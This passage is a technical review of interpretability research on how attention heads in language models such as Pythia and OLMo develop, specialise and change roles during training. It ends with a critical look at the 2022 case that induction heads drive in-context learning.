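Retrieval heads copy a needed fact from far back in the text. A retrieval head has to find the answer to a question, whereas an induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token. Bayram tested for retrieval heads by hiding a sentence with a five-character passphrase in a long passage from a book and ending the prompt with a request for the passphrase. A head counts as a retrieval head if, in more than 10 percent of the prompts, the token it attends to most is part of the hidden sentence.

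In OLMo 2 7B, about 100 of the 1,024 heads passed this test from the first checkpoint studied, at 84 billion tokens, until 2,014 billion. The number then rose and stayed between 300 and 449, except for a brief drop to 112 at step 700,000. Bayram describes the rise as abrupt but notes that it was observed in a single run and may depend on that run's data or learning rate.

About 100 retrieval heads existed by 84 billion tokens, and their number increased greatly at 2 trillion. The increase may not have been necessary for the ability. In the finished model, Bayram found 87 retrieval heads in one test, and ablating them reduced accuracy on the passphrase task from 100 percent to zero. Ablating 87 random heads had no effect.

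It is also unclear how the figure of 87 fits with the increase, because counts for the finished model range from 81 to 95, while those at late checkpoints in the first stage of training range from 300 to 449. The short second stage or the averaging of weights afterwards may have removed most of these heads. Different test settings could also explain the gap, since the count depends on the context length and the cut-off.

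The scoring rule could also exaggerate a small change. A head that gives 45 percent of its attention to the first token and 40 percent to the passphrase scores zero on that prompt. If the two percentages swap, it gets full credit. A slight weakening of attention sinks could therefore make many heads count as retrieval heads at once. Bayram also recorded the total attention to the hidden sentence, and plotting that total across the same checkpoints would show whether attention changed as abruptly as the count did.

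### Heads involved in factual recall

Studying facts that a model has to remember from training, rather than find in its prompt, requires a different test. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used 160 facts, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", to examine OLMo 7B at 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, and in its finished form. For each predicted token, they traced the largest contributions back through the model and recorded which heads were on the route.

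They then labelled the heads by how widely they contribute. On average, a general head is on the route for more than 10 percent of all tokens in the sentences. A relation head passes the same cut-off only for the answers to one type of question, such as questions about capitals, and a fact-specific head only for the answer for a single fact. Another category covers heads that mainly help to predict the subject and answer.

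| Label | Heads at 20 billion tokens | Heads late in training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-specific | 11 | 99 |

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that heads first take on general roles and specialise later. The specialised groups did grow faster, by a factor of about nine compared with 2.5 for general heads. But all three kinds were already present at the first checkpoint, so the study shows when they grew, not when they first appeared.

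The way heads are labelled also biases the results toward that conclusion to some extent. A head labelled general can't also be labelled specialised, however important it is for one fact. A head may need to appear on the route for only one token of one answer to be labelled fact-specific, so that label is the most vulnerable to noise. Hakimi and colleagues found the same overall trends with other cut-offs, so the choice of 10 percent is less likely to have produced them.

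The model first reached 80 percent accuracy on questions about places, countries and similar categories at 104 billion tokens, and on questions about people's names at 293 billion. The team suggests that names take longer because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places. Both kinds of question involve recalling a fact, so the number of possible answers may affect the timing as much as the kind of mechanism does.

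### Heads that help with ambiguous words

"Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun like this to the word that shows which meaning is intended. To measure a model's ability to distinguish the meanings, they tested how well the distance between its internal representations of the noun in two sentences predicts people's ratings of how related the meanings are.

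In Pythia, performance changed markedly around steps 1,000 and 2,000 (2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens). The 14M model was close to its final level by step 2,000, while larger models kept improving. Over roughly the same period, two heads in the third layer of the 14M model began to attend strongly to the modifier.

However, in all of these sentences the modifier comes right before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would also pass the test. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted a short phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two heads still attended to "friendly". The other, which had attended most strongly to the modifier in the original sentences, now attended mainly to "of". It attended somewhat more to modifiers than to preceding words in general, but most of its earlier attention to the modifier came from attending one token back.

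The head that passed this test failed another, in which a verb settled the meaning, as in "swung the bat". Other heads in the 14M model attended to the verb. The 410M model had several heads that handled changes in both the position and the type of the word that settled the meaning.

Both heads in the 14M model contribute to the ability. From about step 1,000, performance fell more when Rivière and Trott disabled the pair's attention than when they disabled two other heads in the same layer. In the 410M model, disabling six of the best candidates had a far smaller effect, and no effect on the final model's best layer. The evidence that the model relies on the heads that seem most specialised is therefore weaker for the larger model.

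### Do simple patterns come first?

The table lists the dates with their criteria. "Or earlier" means the heads were already present at the first checkpoint examined, except in the first row, where the evidence for earlier checkpoints conflicts.

| Kind of head | Model | Criterion | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Pythia 1B | One head with a ratio of 50 | 2.1 or earlier |
| Induction | Pythia 70M to 2.8B | Rise in the circuit's score | Soon after 2 |
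| Name-mover | Pythia 70M to 2.8B | Rise in the circuit's score | 2 to 8 |
| Word-sense | Pythia 14M | Attention to the modifier rises with performance | About 2 to 4 |
| Attention sink | Pythia 1B | 10% of heads | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Attention sink | Pythia 1B | 50% of heads | 80 to 300 |
| Fact-specific | OLMo 7B | On the route for one fact's answer | 20 or earlier |
| Retrieval | OLMo 2 7B | Top attention on the hidden sentence in over 10% of prompts | 84 or earlier |

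For most of the kinds of head that seem to appear last, researchers did not examine early checkpoints. The studies of fact-specific and retrieval heads began at 20 and 84 billion tokens, respectively, so these heads could have formed long before then. Sinks have the simplest pattern, yet half of Pythia's heads become sinks only after 80 billion tokens, so simplicity doesn't predict when a pattern will become common.

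The best evidence that simple heads come first comes from comparing induction heads with name-mover heads, because Tigges and colleagues scored both in the same models at the same checkpoints. The way these heads depend on one another is also a reason to expect this order. In the fully trained Pythia 160M, name-mover heads rely on S-Inhibition heads to find the right name, and S-Inhibition heads rely on induction heads. A name-mover head therefore can't fully work until the earlier parts of the circuit do.

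The parts of a circuit don't necessarily form in the order the finished circuit uses them. In the simplified theory of induction, attention to the previous token forms last, even though the finished circuit uses it first. Name-mover heads could likewise learn to copy whatever name they attend to before other heads can direct them to the right one.

Complicated functions are also harder to detect. Attending one token back is easy to see in a head's attention pattern, whatever the rest of the model can do. A circuit score requires the model to perform the task, and the function-vector score, which climbs slowly from about step 16,000 in Pythia, requires later layers that can use the head's output. Both scores can therefore date the head too late. The opposite error occurs with the 14M model's word-sense heads, where a complicated function seems to appear early because a simple pattern passes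 the test.

A fairer comparison would score every head for every attention pattern, whether or not it belongs to a circuit, and date each kind by the first head that clearly exceeds its score on random targets. Repeating this on the ten runs per size in PolyPythias would show whether the order holds across seeds. Researchers could also copy a head's output from an early checkpoint into a later one to test whether the output is useful before the rest of the model can use it. Until someone runs these tests, the evidence supports an order for induction and name-mover heads in Pythia, but not a general progression from simple heads to complicated ones.

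## Heads that lose their role while the ability remains

A model that has learned induction usually keeps the ability, but some of its early induction heads may stop doing induction while other heads take over. Researchers call this turnover. Because of it, a finished model doesn't reliably show which heads did induction earlier in training.

### Overlap between the first and final circuits

The usual measure of turnover is Jaccard overlap, the number of heads that two circuits share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

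$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical circuits have an overlap of 1, and circuits with no heads in common have an overlap of 0. Suppose an early circuit contains heads P, Q, R, S and T, and the final circuit contains P, Q and U. They share two of the six distinct heads, so the overlap is 0.33. A researcher who checks only how many of the final heads were already in the early circuit will find two of three, or 67 percent, because that measure ignores R, S and T.

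For induction, Xu reports that two thirds of the final heads had passed the screen by 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 10 billion in OLMo 1B and 41 billion in OLMoE, which is between 0.3 and 2 percent of each training run. But the first circuit, meaning the heads above the cut-off at the first checkpoint where any head passed, overlaps with the final circuit by only 0.29 to 0.33. The table shows the only head counts that fit the overlaps, circuit sizes and dropped heads reported in the paper.

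| Model | First circuit | Final circuit | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

Pythia has the same counts as the invented example. In OLMo, no head dropped out, and the overlap is low because two heads joined later. The Jaccard measure doesn't distinguish this kind of growth from replacement. The OLMo figure also depends on an unclear date. Xu puts the first circuit at about 10 billion tokens, but elsewhere counts two of the three final heads at that checkpoint, which would make the overlap 0.67.

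With so few heads, one borderline case makes a large difference to the overlap. Pythia's L5·H7 ended training just below the cut-off of 50, and the overlap would have been 0.5 if it had stayed above. Xu found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5 with cut-offs from 30 to 100. Even the lowest is far above chance, since random sets of five and three heads out of Pythia's 128 would share about 0.1 heads on average.

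### What former induction heads become

The heads that dropped out were among the strongest early on, as the induction ratios of individual heads show.

| Head | Model | Ratio in the first circuit's checkpoint | Ratio at the end | Function at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4·H4 | Pythia 1B | 172 | 182 | Induction |
| L5·H7 | Pythia 1B | 164 | About 50 | Attention sink |
| L7·H15 | OLMoE | 165 | 3 | Duplicate-token |
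| L6·H1 | OLMoE | 156 | 1 | Duplicate-token |
| L10·H2 | OLMoE | 59 | 20 | Attention sink |
| L9·H8 | OLMoE | 25 | 165 | Induction |
| L12·H8 | OLMo 1B | 1 | 56 | Induction |

L6·H1 used to attend to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, but by the end of training it attends to the earlier copy itself, one position back. In other models, some induction heads become function-vector heads, which Xu's six classes don't include.

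Xu tested whether the former induction heads still mattered by ablating them and measuring accuracy on the random-token induction test. For comparison, Xu did the same with four to eight random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Change at the first circuit's checkpoint | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three former induction heads, now sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 |
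| Pythia: the final circuit | | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: all former induction heads | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: L6·H1 alone, now duplicate-token | | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: L10·H2 alone, now a sink | | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

Removing the heads that became sinks from the finished models causes no detectable loss. L6·H1 still matters, although its induction score has collapsed. Xu argues that this head changed roles within the circuit, because finding the earlier copy of a token is itself a step in induction. Another OLMoE head, L3·H15, supports this. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and its induction ratio never exceeded 1, yet removing it causes a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

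The simple two-head circuit has no duplicate-detection step, because the induction head finds its target using information from a previous-token head. A later head could perhaps use the position of the earlier copy to attend to the token after it. Xu's ablations show that OLMoE's performance on this test depends on its duplicate-token heads, but they don't show how later heads use the information.

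The finished models get only 4 to 5 percent of the test sequences right, so a loss of 3.1 points removes about two thirds of OLMoE's correct answers, or roughly 62 out of 96. Removing the former induction heads lowers accuracy by 4.0 points, and removing the late joiners lowers it by 4.3. Together these losses exceed the model's total accuracy of 4.8 percent, so many correct answers must depend on both groups.

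The induction capability weakened considerably on the test in the same table, although Xu describes it as stable while its heads change. A model can't lose more accuracy than it has, so Pythia must have scored at least 10.2 percent when its first circuit formed, more than twice its final 4.05 percent. OLMoE's accuracy also fell by more than half.

By contrast, no attention sink dropped out between the appearance of the first sinks and the end of training, and the number of heads above the cut-off grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, 11 to 202 in OLMo and 4 to 176 in OLMoE. OLMoE's "self" heads, which attend to the current token, changed the most. Their number rose only from 37 to 44, but 22 of the original 37 left and 29 others joined, so plotting the number alone would hide nearly all of this change.

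Only OLMoE has induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads, and Xu expects the heads that drop out to differ from run to run.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Name-mover and successor heads can also lose their roles. Tigges and colleagues plotted the strongest heads of each kind in Pythia 160M. One name-mover head, the seventh head of the fifth layer, acquired its function after 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost its function near the end of training, as a head in the last layer was becoming a stronger successor head. Performance on the tasks hardly changed. They suggest that self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that stops working, may contribute to this stability, but they did not test this.

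They then asked whether the model still solved the "Mary and John" sentences through the same chain of induction, S-Inhibition and name-mover heads. To measure each connection in the chain, they used path patching, which changes a component's output but lets the change reach the prediction only along a chosen route. The score for a connection is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the named heads along this route}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could act along this route}}$$

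If cutting off the S-Inhibition heads from the name-mover heads lowers the gap between the two names by 1.5 logits, and cutting off all earlier heads lowers it by 2, the S-Inhibition heads' share of the effect is 75 percent. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the shares were generally above 50 percent. For the last step, from the name-mover and copy-suppression heads to the prediction, they were above 70 percent. None of the shares changed sharply when individual heads gained or lost their functions.

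This is good evidence that the overall division of labour lasted, but it is less informative about the details. The team chose the heads again at each checkpoint, partly by how much ablating them hurt performance, which favours high shares. Each share also covers a whole group of heads, so it can stay the same while the work moves between heads in the group.

Whether the circuit stayed "the same" depends on which properties have to match. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which circuits can correspond: function, when they develop, position in the model, how their parts interact, and location in weight space. These distinctions are meant for comparing models, but they also work for one model at two checkpoints. The circuit in Pythia 160M kept its functions and the interactions between them, but the positions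 of the heads that performed them changed. In Trott's comparison of Pythia runs with different seeds, previous-token heads likewise developed on a similar schedule but in less consistent positions.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, measured how many heads it takes to carry the answer to a "Mary and John" sentence. They ran Pythia 160M on two prompts with different right answers and copied the outputs of selected heads at the last token from the second run into the first. If the model then preferred the second prompt's answer, the heads had carried it. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this happened on more than 90 percent of the prompts.

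In the training run examined most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 to the end. Over that period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent, and the smallest sufficient set found grew from one head to five. The size of this set changed 12 times between successive checkpoints. Some of these changes probably reflect only small shifts in success rate, because a head that slips from 91 to 89 percent no longer counts as sufficient. The fall from 93 to 29 percent doesn't depend on that cut-off.

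The ten Pythia 160M runs also ended up needing different numbers of heads. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set that He and colleagues found had five heads. All ten models answered between 91 and 99 percent of the prompts correctly, so accuracy gives little indication of how many heads are involved.

### How subject-verb agreement moved between heads

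In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of one group of heads taking over from another. They tested Pythia 1B and the ten runs of Pythia 410M on sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors", where the verb has to agree with "guard" and not with the nearer noun. A model gets credit only if it chooses the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of a sentence.

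At step 512, every model scored below 2 percent because it favored the singular verb whatever the subject. At step 2,000, Pythia 1B scored 99.0 percent and the median 410M run scored 96.9 percent. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 94.8 and 91.7 percent, respectively.

To measure a head's contribution, the team used the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verbs. They then made two changes to the head's output. Replacing it with its average over many sentences gives its necessity. Replacing it with its output on the sentence with the opposite subject, "The guards near the doctors", gives its sufficiency:

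$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{average}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{opposite}}}$$

Here $G_{\text{opposite}}$ is the gap when the model reads the opposite sentence, still counted in favour of the original verb. In the finished Pythia 1B, $G$ is 3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one, and $G_{\text{opposite}}$ is −3.48. Averaging the output of head L13·H7 reduces the gap to 1.15, so its necessity is $(3.48 - 1.15)/3.48$, or 67 percent. Swapping the output reverses the gap to −1.25, so its sufficiency is $(3.48 + 1.25)/6.96$, or 68 percent. "Sufficient" here means that swapping the head's output is enough to change the verb, not that the head could do the task with the rest of the model disabled.

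The next table follows Pythia 1B's three main heads. Each score is the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | L15·H7 | L15·H2 | L13·H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 42.5% | 48.4% | Below 2% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Below 4% |
| 5,000 | 10.5 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 16.8 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 37.7 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
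| 50,000 | 104.9 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

L13·H7's contribution grew gradually and passed that of L15·H7 between 17 and 38 billion tokens. At step 2,000, when the model was most accurate, L13·H7 contributed almost nothing, although it later became the main contributor. Someone who studied only L13·H7 would therefore date the mechanism much later than the ability.

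Turnover was common in the 410M runs too. The set of three highest-scoring heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in all ten runs, and the leading head changed in six. Only two of those six were the outlier runs with loss spikes.

The "sparsification" in the paper's title refers to neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, rather than heads. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position by their estimated support for agreement, then counted how many top-ranked neurons they needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50 percent. In Pythia 1B, this number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000 and was 31 at the end. Fewer neurons accounted for half of the effect, but the rest of the network still contributed. With a cut-off of 70 percent, the number rose again at the end of training.

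The important neurons changed much less than the heads. All 21 from step 18,000 were among the 42 from step 8,000, and 20 of them were still in the set at step 50,000. Yao and colleagues blocked one head at a time and found that many of these neurons at first influenced the verb through L15·H7 and later did so through L13·H7. The model seems to have kept much of its mechanism for detecting plural subjects but changed the route that carries the result to the verb.

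In one 410M run, the neurons changed as well. The loss spiked at around step 83,000, but agreement was not harmed. Twelve neurons accounted for half of the effect at step 50,000, and none of them were among the 30 that accounted for half at the end.

For the fully trained Pythia 1B, the team built a circuit by hand from L13·H7 and 18 neurons, with a necessity of 78 percent and a sufficiency of 83 percent. The circuit also worked on Wikipedia sentences but failed when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb. L15·H2, which is outside the circuit, still carries part of the signal, so the 19 components are not the whole mechanism.

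The work does not correspondingly tend to concentrate in fewer heads. In eight of the ten 410M runs, the leading head's score was lower at the end than at step 2,000, and the average fell from 69 to 58 percent. Pythia 1B is an exception among these models, because one head came to dominate.

### When removing a head has no effect, or helps

A head can also seem unimportant because other heads do the same work. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested Pythia 1B on choosing the right closing bracket in nested brackets. They ablated the eight heads of the first layer one at a time and then together, and measured how much the model's preference for the right bracket over the others dropped.

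| Step | Preference before ablation | Sum of the eight separate drops | Drop when all eight are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 3.55 | 0.08 | 2.80 |
| 143,000 | 3.54 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

At step 32,000, removing the first-layer heads one at a time has little effect on the preference, but removing them together eliminates most of it. By the end of training, the separate effects nearly add up to the joint effect. The preference is equally strong at both steps. Single ablations would therefore make these heads appear to become important late in training, even though the main change was in how much they could replace one another.

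Removing heads sometimes improves a model. *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* (Tran, 2026) studies heads that connect the parts of technical terms such as "screen reader" and "alt text". Removing these heads lowered accuracy by 16.7 points in Pythia 160M but raised it by 33.3 points in Pythia 2.8B. Tran concludes that the larger model no longer needs such heads and has replaced them with something better.

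The two models were trained separately, so comparing them can't show that any head lost its role over time. The checkpoints provide more direct evidence. Binding and accuracy were positively correlated early in training (0.57) and weakly negatively correlated later (−0.20). The ablation effect sizes are also uncertain. They are exactly a sixth and a third, and neither is possible with a whole number of the study's 205 prompts, so the ablation tests probably used far fewer.

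Removing binding heads made almost no difference in OLMo 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, which already recognised nearly all of the terms. Binding heads appeared to improve performance in four of five GPT-2 runs that differed only in their seed, and to reduce it in the fifth. The difference between the two Pythia models could therefore be due to their seeds as well as their size.

### Screening every head at every checkpoint

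Because some heads lose the induction role while others take it on, the number of induction heads in Pythia 1B appears to rise or fall across checkpoints depending on which heads the researcher follows.

| Heads followed | Above the cut-off at 6.3 billion tokens | Above the cut-off at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The three final heads, traced backwards | 2 | 3 |
| The five first heads, traced forwards | 5 | 2 |
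| All 128 heads, screened at both checkpoints | 5 | 3 |

Tracking only the heads in the circuit at the last checkpoint makes the circuit seem to grow, because it misses the three heads that dropped out. Tracking only those in the circuit at the first checkpoint exaggerates the decline, because it misses the one that joined later. Only screening all heads again at each checkpoint gives the right number at both the first and the last, and researchers should record which heads pass as well as how many.

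The same applies to other kinds of head. Hakimi and colleagues found that heads involved in factual recall often switched between specialised and inactive. They also found that the number of specialised heads grew only because more became specialised than became inactive. Some of these switches may be noise in the labels.

A fresh attention screen would still miss OLMoE's L6·H1, which stopped attending like an induction head but remained necessary for induction. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) describes mismatches between attention pattern and function near the start of training. In OLMo at step 1,000, the heads that would become attention sinks mattered to the model before they had developed the attention pattern. In Pythia at step 512, one group of heads had its final attention pattern but did not yet have the function. The study selected its heads from the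 end of training, so it could not detect heads that had the function early and lost it.

Attention scores therefore need to be checked by ablating heads, both singly and in groups, at several checkpoints. The ablated heads should include those that no longer pass the screen and those with related functions, such as duplicate-token heads. When the model's accuracy is as low as in Xu's induction test, each ablation also needs several random controls.

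## The 2022 case that in-context learning begins with induction heads

Heads change roles during training, so examining only a finished model can't reveal how an ability began. Tracing the origin of in-context learning requires checkpoints from the time when it first appears, which Olsson and colleagues examined in 2022. They proposed that induction heads carry out most of the in-context learning in large transformers. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count this work among the successes of research on training, but add that later findings have complicated the link between induction heads and in-context learning.

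### The hypothesis

Literal copying is unlikely to explain most in-context learning, since much of what makes a later word easier to predict isn't an exact repetition. The strongest form of the hypothesis therefore relies on loose matching, in which a head finds an earlier token that resembles the current one and predicts something that resembles that earlier token's successor. If the two matched tokens are the same word in English and French, this rule amounts to translating word by word. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads, using much the same mechanism as the two-layer circuit, could account for the majority of in-context learning in transformers of any size. They described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

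### The 34 models

The team followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. The table shows the 18 at the centre of the study.

| Series | Models | Size | Checkpoints per model | Heads ablated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, without MLPs | 6 | 1 to 6 layers | 200, every 50 steps | Yes |
| Small, with MLPs | 6 | 1 to 6 layers | 200, every 50 steps | Yes |
| Full-scale | 6 | 4 to 40 layers, up to 13 billion weights | 14 or 15, at doubling intervals | No |

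The other 16 include small models trained only on books and models with a modified architecture. The small models trained for about 10 billion tokens, so their checkpoints are only about 50 million tokens apart.

At each checkpoint, the team measured the loss on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and computed prefix-matching scores for the heads. In the small models, they also removed heads one at a time and measured the loss again. The largest of these models has only 72 heads, but repeating the ablations throughout training brought the total to more than 50,000.

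### What changed together

Early in training, the models predicted the 500th token of a passage only slightly better than the 50th, with a loss gap of under 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap rose to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there.

Olsson and colleagues say that over 75 percent of the final difference forms in this window. That figure requires a starting value of 0.1 nats or less. If the starting value were 0.15 nats, the share would be 63 percent, still a majority.

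Several other things changed in the same window:

- Induction heads formed.
- The loss curve showed a bump, a short stretch in which the loss fell faster than just before. Everywhere else in training, the curve flattened steadily.
- Loss began to keep falling well beyond the 50th token of a passage, where it had previously almost levelled off.
- The pattern of losses on 10,000 individual tokens, which the team plotted in two dimensions, changed direction sharply.

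The loss curve averages over every kind of token, so learning arithmetic, for example, would barely affect it. A visible bump therefore means that predictions changed across much of the text.

One-layer models showed none of these changes. Their token-loss difference stayed small, they formed no induction heads and their loss curve had no bump.

The dates vary more than the headline window suggests. In a more detailed description of the small models, the team puts the change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. These models used about a million tokens per step and contexts of 8,192 tokens. For those settings, the law that Aoyama and colleagues later fitted predicts that induction heads start to form at roughly 0.4 billion tokens. This is too early, but no one has tested the law at such long contexts.

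In the small models, the change also overlaps with a scheduled rise in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The rate rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. This is unlikely to explain the jump, because one-layer models followed the same schedule and showed no jump. Most of the models also received the same text in the same order, so the data could have played a part, but the change looked much the same in the models trained only on books.

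### The smeared-key experiment

The absence of a jump in one-layer models fits the hypothesis, because an induction head normally needs an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues considered this weak evidence by itself, since one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. They therefore gave one-layer models the missing ingredient. In a "smeared-key" model, each head blends the key at each position with the key from the position before:

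$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head has its own trainable number $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a value between 0 and 1. A head can therefore learn to use each position's own key, the previous position's key, or any mixture of the two.

Suppose a head processes "Then Mrs Dursley waved and Mrs", and for each word it uses a mix of 10 percent that word's own key and 90 percent the previous word's key. For simplicity, assume that the query from the last "Mrs" scores 10 against the unmixed key of another "Mrs" and 0 against the unmixed key of any other word.

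| Position | Token | Score with ordinary keys | Score with smeared keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Then | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Mrs | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | Dursley | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | waved | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | and | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Mrs | 10 | 1 |

With ordinary keys, the head attends to the two copies of "Mrs". With smeared keys, 99.9 percent of its attention goes to "Dursley". The values are unchanged, so the head can copy "Dursley" into the prediction, and a single layer is enough for induction.

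With smeared keys, one-layer models showed the jump in the token-loss difference that they otherwise lack, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual. The paper mentions "two-layer and larger models", but it lists smeared-key versions with only one or two layers, so the evidence for an earlier jump comes from two-layer models.

The team changed how easily induction heads can form and found that in-context learning shifted with them. This is stronger evidence than seeing the two change at the same time, since one could cause the other or something else could cause both. Ablating a head in a finished model can't replace this experiment because, as Barez and colleagues point out, ablation shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation produced the ability.

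If induction heads were only one of several major causes, the experiment should have shown part of the improvement coming early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues report that the results instead matched what they expected if induction heads were the main mechanism.

However, smeared keys may also help in other ways, such as by letting a head respond to particular pairs of neighbouring tokens without copying anything. The experiment shows that access to the previous token's key is enough to produce the jump, but not that only induction heads benefit from this access.

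*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) extends the idea by blending neighbouring values as well as neighbouring keys, using four learned numbers per head, to make induction easier to learn. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) instead discourages induction during training by ignoring the loss on tokens that induction could predict.

### Ablations in small models

To measure what each head contributes, Olsson and colleagues ran a model and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing every head to attend to the same places as before. Removing a head could therefore change what later heads output, but not where they attended.

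This method largely hides the contribution of previous-token heads, whose main role in induction is to help the induction head find its target. It works better for induction heads. In the small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the jump to the end of training.

Removing most other heads made the token-loss difference larger. A model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from the context. If an ablation damages that knowledge, the context can improve the model's predictions more, and the gap in loss between early and late tokens grows. A larger difference therefore doesn't always mean a better model.

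Ablating heads is especially informative in models without MLPs because the logits are almost a plain sum of the heads' contributions and a term that depends only on the current token. All in-context learning must therefore come from the heads. In models with MLPs, a head's output may matter only in combination with something else. An MLP might also use information from two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so both heads would look unimportant when ablated separately.

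The results were less consistent for models with MLPs. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from removing the others. The six-layer model without MLPs also had an unexplained exception. One head that developed late in training was not an induction head, yet removing it had an effect similar to reversing the early change in the model's predictions.

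Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently tested the mechanism in two-layer models without MLPs and described the results in a comment published with the paper. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the loss difference caused by ablating the head. Restricting the induction head's attention to the first token and exact matches recovered about 65 percent, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10 percent. The standard description of an induction head is therefore a good approximation, though about a quarter of the effect remained unexplained.

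### From small models to large ones

The team did not ablate heads in the full-scale models. The largest has 1,600 heads, and the compute needed to ablate every head in a model grows faster than the model's size. The team estimated that a model ten times as large would need about 21 times as much compute.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes induction heads that do more than copy in a 13-billion-parameter model. When the model reads a translated sentence, one of these heads attends to the matching word in the other language. Another handles a made-up labelling task. Each line has a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a number that labels the combination, so "March fish" is labelled 0 and "blue cherry" is labelled 3. When the model is about to predict a label, the head gives about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination. Since the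 four combinations are equally common, attention spread evenly would give those lines about 25 percent.

Both heads also attend to the right tokens on repeated random text. The same head can therefore do literal and loose matching, which the strong hypothesis requires. But the team picked these heads as examples and didn't measure how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them. The translation head also has a lower copying score, 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. The team suspects that later layers have to process its output before it affects the prediction.

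The remaining argument is based on continuity between small and large models. Models with more than one layer go through the same early jump, reach about the same token-loss difference and form induction heads. If a different mechanism took over in larger models, one might expect some sign of it. Olsson and colleagues treat this as an argument by analogy and warn that large models sometimes behave very differently from small ones.

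They graded their evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they account for most of it.

| Claim | Small, without MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The lower right cell holds the hypothesis that made the paper influential, and its grade of "medium" seems generous. The team graded the smeared-key evidence as weak for large models, and the evidence from selected heads only makes the hypothesis plausible. The grade therefore depends mostly on the coincidence in time, which is also much less precise in large models.

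### Other explanations for the jump

In the full-scale models with up to 16 layers, the checkpoints around the jump are at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. In the two largest models, the later checkpoints are even further apart. Induction heads and in-context learning could have developed up to 2 billion tokens apart and still appeared to change together. The small models, with checkpoints every 50 million tokens, provide much better evidence that the two coincide.

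A more serious objection is that the jump and the induction heads may share a cause. The model may be learning at that point to combine heads from different layers through the residual stream, which would make possible both induction heads and many other mechanisms that need two or more heads. Induction heads would then form at the time of the jump even if other mechanisms produced much of the improvement.

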